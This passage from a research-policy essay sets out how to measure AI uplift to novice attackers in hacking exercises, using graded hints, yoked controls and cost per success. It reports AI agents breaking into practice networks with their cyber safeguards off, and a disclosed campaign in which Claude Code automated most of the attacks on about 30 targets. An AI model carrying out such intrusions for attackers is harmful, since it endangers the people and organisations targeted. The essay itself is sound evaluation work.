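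Tang and colleagues describe a player with no hacking experience who said that their greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask. Researchers can test how much users' questions matter by recording experience with AI before the trial, then calculating the equivalent hint level separately for experienced and inexperienced users, using each group's own hint curve. They could also add an arm that gets both the AI and the level 1 hint. If 50 per cent of novices finish with AI, 30 per cent with the level 1 hint and 75 per cent with both, many who failed with AI alone probably didn't know what to ask it.

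The same player solved several challenges and came second among the players with no experience by asking one question after another and using the answers to set up the next task. A fixed hint can't answer follow-up questions, so rereading it won't help a novice who doesn't know what a port is or whose command fails with an unexpected message. Follow-up questions therefore raise the AI's level.

Many people hardly use them, though. In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a contest in which teams had to submit their conversations with AI. In 29 of the 48 conversations, the team left nearly all the thinking to the model, and these averaged fewer than two exchanges. The seven conversations in which people and AI worked out the problem together averaged about ten. An AI model labelled the conversations, and human reviewers agreed with it on 12 of the 15 they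 checked.

The number of follow-up questions is a poor measure of their value, because people who are stuck ask more. The ten least successful AI users in the reverse engineering study asked about twice as many questions per function (a small section of a program) as the ten most successful.

A trial could measure the value of follow-up questions with a yoked control, a design from psychology. People in an extra arm would each get the transcript of a randomly chosen conversation from the AI arm, with any flags and passwords removed, but could not ask anything themselves. If 50 per cent finish with the live AI and 35 per cent with someone else's transcript, the ability to ask their own questions adds roughly 15 percentage points to the completion rate. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, because people with a transcript can skip to the end, where the useful answer may be.

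### Work the AI does itself

People using a chatbot have to run the commands themselves, but may do little else. Before the competition, most of the players Tang and colleagues surveyed said they preferred to understand a command before running it. During the competition, they typically returned the output 23 seconds after the AI suggested a command, and they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges thought some players were little more than an interface between the AI and the computer.

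A chatbot used like this resembles a walkthrough that adapts to what appears on the screen. When its commands are right, the level of help moves towards the top of the ladder. An agent provides even more help because it also runs the commands.

The contest that Xi and colleagues studied gives some idea of the difference. Teams had ten days for 16 challenges and could choose how much to leave to the AI. The 17 teams that worked with the AI through conversation solved an average of 2.7 challenges. Two teams that used autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three that combined both methods averaged 7.7.

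These averages can't show what effect the agents had. Xi and colleagues warn that teams with more experience and engineering skill were probably more likely to build agents, and there were only five such teams. The figures also cover only the 22 of 38 participating teams that made a valid submission with at least one solved challenge, so they overstate how well a typical team did.

An agent can also change how a novice works. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one student for almost a year. She had run computer systems for about six years but had no hacking experience. She used an agent to attempt five challenges from an Austrian national contest, and the researchers compared her results with the answers of 29 people who had tried the contest's challenges. She also co-wrote the paper, and about seven in ten of the comparison group had some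 experience using AI in their work, so the study can't estimate how much agents help novices.

The agent gave the student an overview of unfamiliar work, and she tried many strategies while spending little time on each. Her experience suggests that a trial should count failed attempts as well as completions. A hint makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, whereas an agent reduces the time spent on attempts that fail. Both raise the completion rate in an exercise with unlimited attempts. If failed attempts set off an alarm, the agent could lose much of its advantage, but a good hint would still be almost as useful.

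Researchers should therefore count the failed attempts in every arm and record whether each command came from the person or the AI, and whether the person changed it. If participants with AI finish as often as those with a level 3 hint but make ten times as many failed attempts, officials should expect the AI to help less against a monitored target.

### When AI beats the walkthrough

When Sperisen and colleagues retested RAND's tasks, Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each one in under an hour. The people supervising it did little more than deal with hung processes.

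Novices with such an agent could well do better than novices at level 4, the top of the ladder, who get the walkthrough. The walkthrough already contains the whole solution, so an AI can do better only by helping with something else, such as typing commands correctly, dealing with errors or keeping going for hours. A result above level 4 would therefore show that execution was holding people back.

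Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that some people would find installing it daunting, and only a trial could show how many would give up.

Newer agents can do much more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest practice network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The model had its cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

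Researchers who want to keep measuring AI help at this level can set harder tasks, compare time and cost, or count what the person still has to do.

#### Harder tasks

The best agents still fail at some tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. It solved none in the top category, "elite".

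Tasks like these are useful for comparing agents, but they would probably be too hard for a hint trial with novices. If a current agent can't solve a task, a beginner with a walkthrough usually can't either, at least within a day. Nearly everyone in the hint arms would fail, so success rates would barely differ between hint levels. Making a task longer has a similar drawback, because every extra command gives a person another chance to make a mistake.

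Designers could choose tasks that suit people better than agents, but this would bias the result against AI. In Tang and colleagues' competition, human teams solved reverse engineering challenges about 10 percentage points more often than the agents did. On one logic challenge, about 92 per cent of the agents succeeded, compared with 44 per cent of the human teams. Tasks that favour people may not stay hard for AI for long. AISI reported in April 2026 that a model had completed its practice network The Last Ones for the first time. It reported that a later version of that model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the harder Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, models had also solved Zero Energy.

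Harder tasks may also lack a solution to turn into hints. Zero Energy has no planted way in, so its builders had no official walkthrough. They could write one afterwards from the log of a successful run, but it would describe a route an AI found, which might not suit a person.

#### Time and cost

When nearly everyone finishes, completion times can still show a difference between the arms. But speed and completion sometimes give different rankings. Anthropic reports that at a contest for technology companies in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. At a Hack The Box contest for human teams and AI teams, the best AI teams were three to four times faster, but the team that completed all 36 challenges was human, according to Help Net Security. The Hack The Box comparison comes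 from a company's report, and the teams were not randomly assigned.

Cost per success combines speed and completion in one number. The next table reuses the times and completion rates for three hint levels from the earlier invented example and adds an invented arm of novices with an agent. An hour of a person's time counts as $20.

| Arm | Average hours of a person's time | AI fees per person | Finished | Cost per success |
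|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 7.5 | None | 20% | $750 |
| Level 2 | 6.2 | None | 45% | $276 |
| Level 4 (walkthrough) | 3.4 | None | 85% | $80 |
| Agent | 0.5 | $10 | 95% | $21 |

For the agent, the calculation is

(0.5 × $20 + $10) / 0.95 ≈ $21

The agent's completion rate is only slightly higher than the walkthrough's, but its cost per success is a little over a quarter of the walkthrough's, because the novice can start the agent and do something else. Cost per success can keep falling even when completion rates reach 100 per cent, so it can still be used to tell which of two agents is better.

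Cost per success depends on prices, which change. The same agent may cost half as much next year, and an attacker's time may be worth far more or less than $20 an hour, so researchers should also report the hours and fees separately. This measure is also more relevant to a criminal group planning a thousand attacks than to someone planning one.

AISI uses another scale with no fixed top. It estimates the longest task an AI can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task models complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. The scale is good for tracking models, but it doesn't measure what a novice could achieve with a model's help.

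#### What the person still has to do

An official can judge who could carry out an attack by looking at what the agent still needs from its user. Many people could install an agent and restart it when it hangs, but far fewer could recognise that it has misread the encryption.

In an example from Tang and colleagues, an agent failed five of the competition's 17 challenges. Its developers went back to those five and helped it when it got stuck, and it solved two of them, which lifted its score from second place to first. On one of the two, the agent kept trying to run a program that needed a screen on a machine without one. A person with reverse engineering experience told it to read the code instead, gave it a password list that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to inspect more of the program.

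These actions required different kinds of knowledge. The advice to read the code resembles a level 2 hint, and the advice to inspect more of the program resembles level 1. Fetching the password list required access to a file more than insight. Researchers could therefore give the graded hints to the agent and find the lowest level at which it finishes. If the agent needs no hint, its user needs no hacking knowledge. If it needs level 2, the user has to supply something that a level 2 hint would contain.

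Researchers would need to record everything people tell the agent. Xi and colleagues rejected one supposedly autonomous run because someone had told the agent which weaknesses to exploit, so nobody could know what the agent had found for itself. In a trial, researchers shouldn't exclude such runs, since drawing on your own knowledge is part of using the tool, but they should report them separately.

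Some human actions won't have been necessary. To check whether one was, researchers can save a copy of the system just before the person stepped in and run the agent from that point several times without help. If it succeeds in eight runs out of ten, the person mostly saved it time. If it always fails, the action was probably essential.

Reporting the share of the work the AI did would be less informative. Just Security describes a hacking campaign disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude Code automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work against about 30 targets. The remaining 10 to 20 per cent might have been routine approvals that almost anyone could give, or a few decisions that only an experienced hacker could make.

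### Real targets have no official walkthrough

One could object that there is little point in learning that AI help is as good as a level 4 hint, because attackers of a real target will never have one. A hospital, for example, doesn't publish instructions for breaking into its network.

The usual reply would be that the ladder is a scale for measuring the AI's effect, not a model of the attacker. In a hint trial, the internet-only arm represents attackers without AI, and the hint arms provide the scale. This answers the objection as long as people use the hint level only to describe what happened in the trial. The objection is also weaker for known flaws, because security researchers often publish instructions for exploiting them and some organisations are slow to install the fixes.

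The reply fails when someone uses the level to predict results on a real network. People doing an exercise know there is a way in, and the task description usually tells them roughly where to start. On a real target, most of the work may be finding out whether there is a way in, and a ladder that begins with a known weakness doesn't measure help with that. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that agents from 2025 were very good at directed tasks but did worse on less directed, more realistic ones.

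The AI may also be more helpful with an exercise than with the code on a real network. With AI, the experts in Basque and colleagues' study got through four functions with well-known algorithms much faster, but spent several times longer on two functions written specially for the programs. If an exercise tests mostly familiar techniques and the target runs mostly custom software, the equivalent level from the exercise will probably overstate how much the AI helps on the target.

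Recent models weaken that argument, since they found ways into Zero Energy that nobody had planted. But AISI's result shows what the agents can do alone and doesn't measure their help on a hint scale. A hint level measured on an exercise might be too high or too low for such a network, and researchers couldn't check it without a walkthrough.

AISI has noted that its practice networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. In exercises like these, the equivalent hint level may be too high for an AI that makes many failed attempts, because setting off alerts has no penalty.

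The reply also fails if a government bases a rule on the level, such as requiring tighter safeguards for any model that reaches level 3. Choosing level 3 assumes that a model that gives this much help in an exercise would give a dangerous amount outside it, and the hint arms can't show whether that is true.

Researchers could test part of this assumption with flaws recently found and repaired in real software. The person who found the flaw usually knows how to exploit it, so researchers can turn that solution into hints and run the trial on a private copy of the unrepaired version. The flaw should be newer than the model's training data, and neither the AI nor the participants should be able to look up the solution. Researchers would then compare the AI's level on several such flaws with its level on ordinary exercises. If AI matched level 3 on the exercises but only level 1 on the real software,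 officials should use the lower level when judging attacks on software of that kind.
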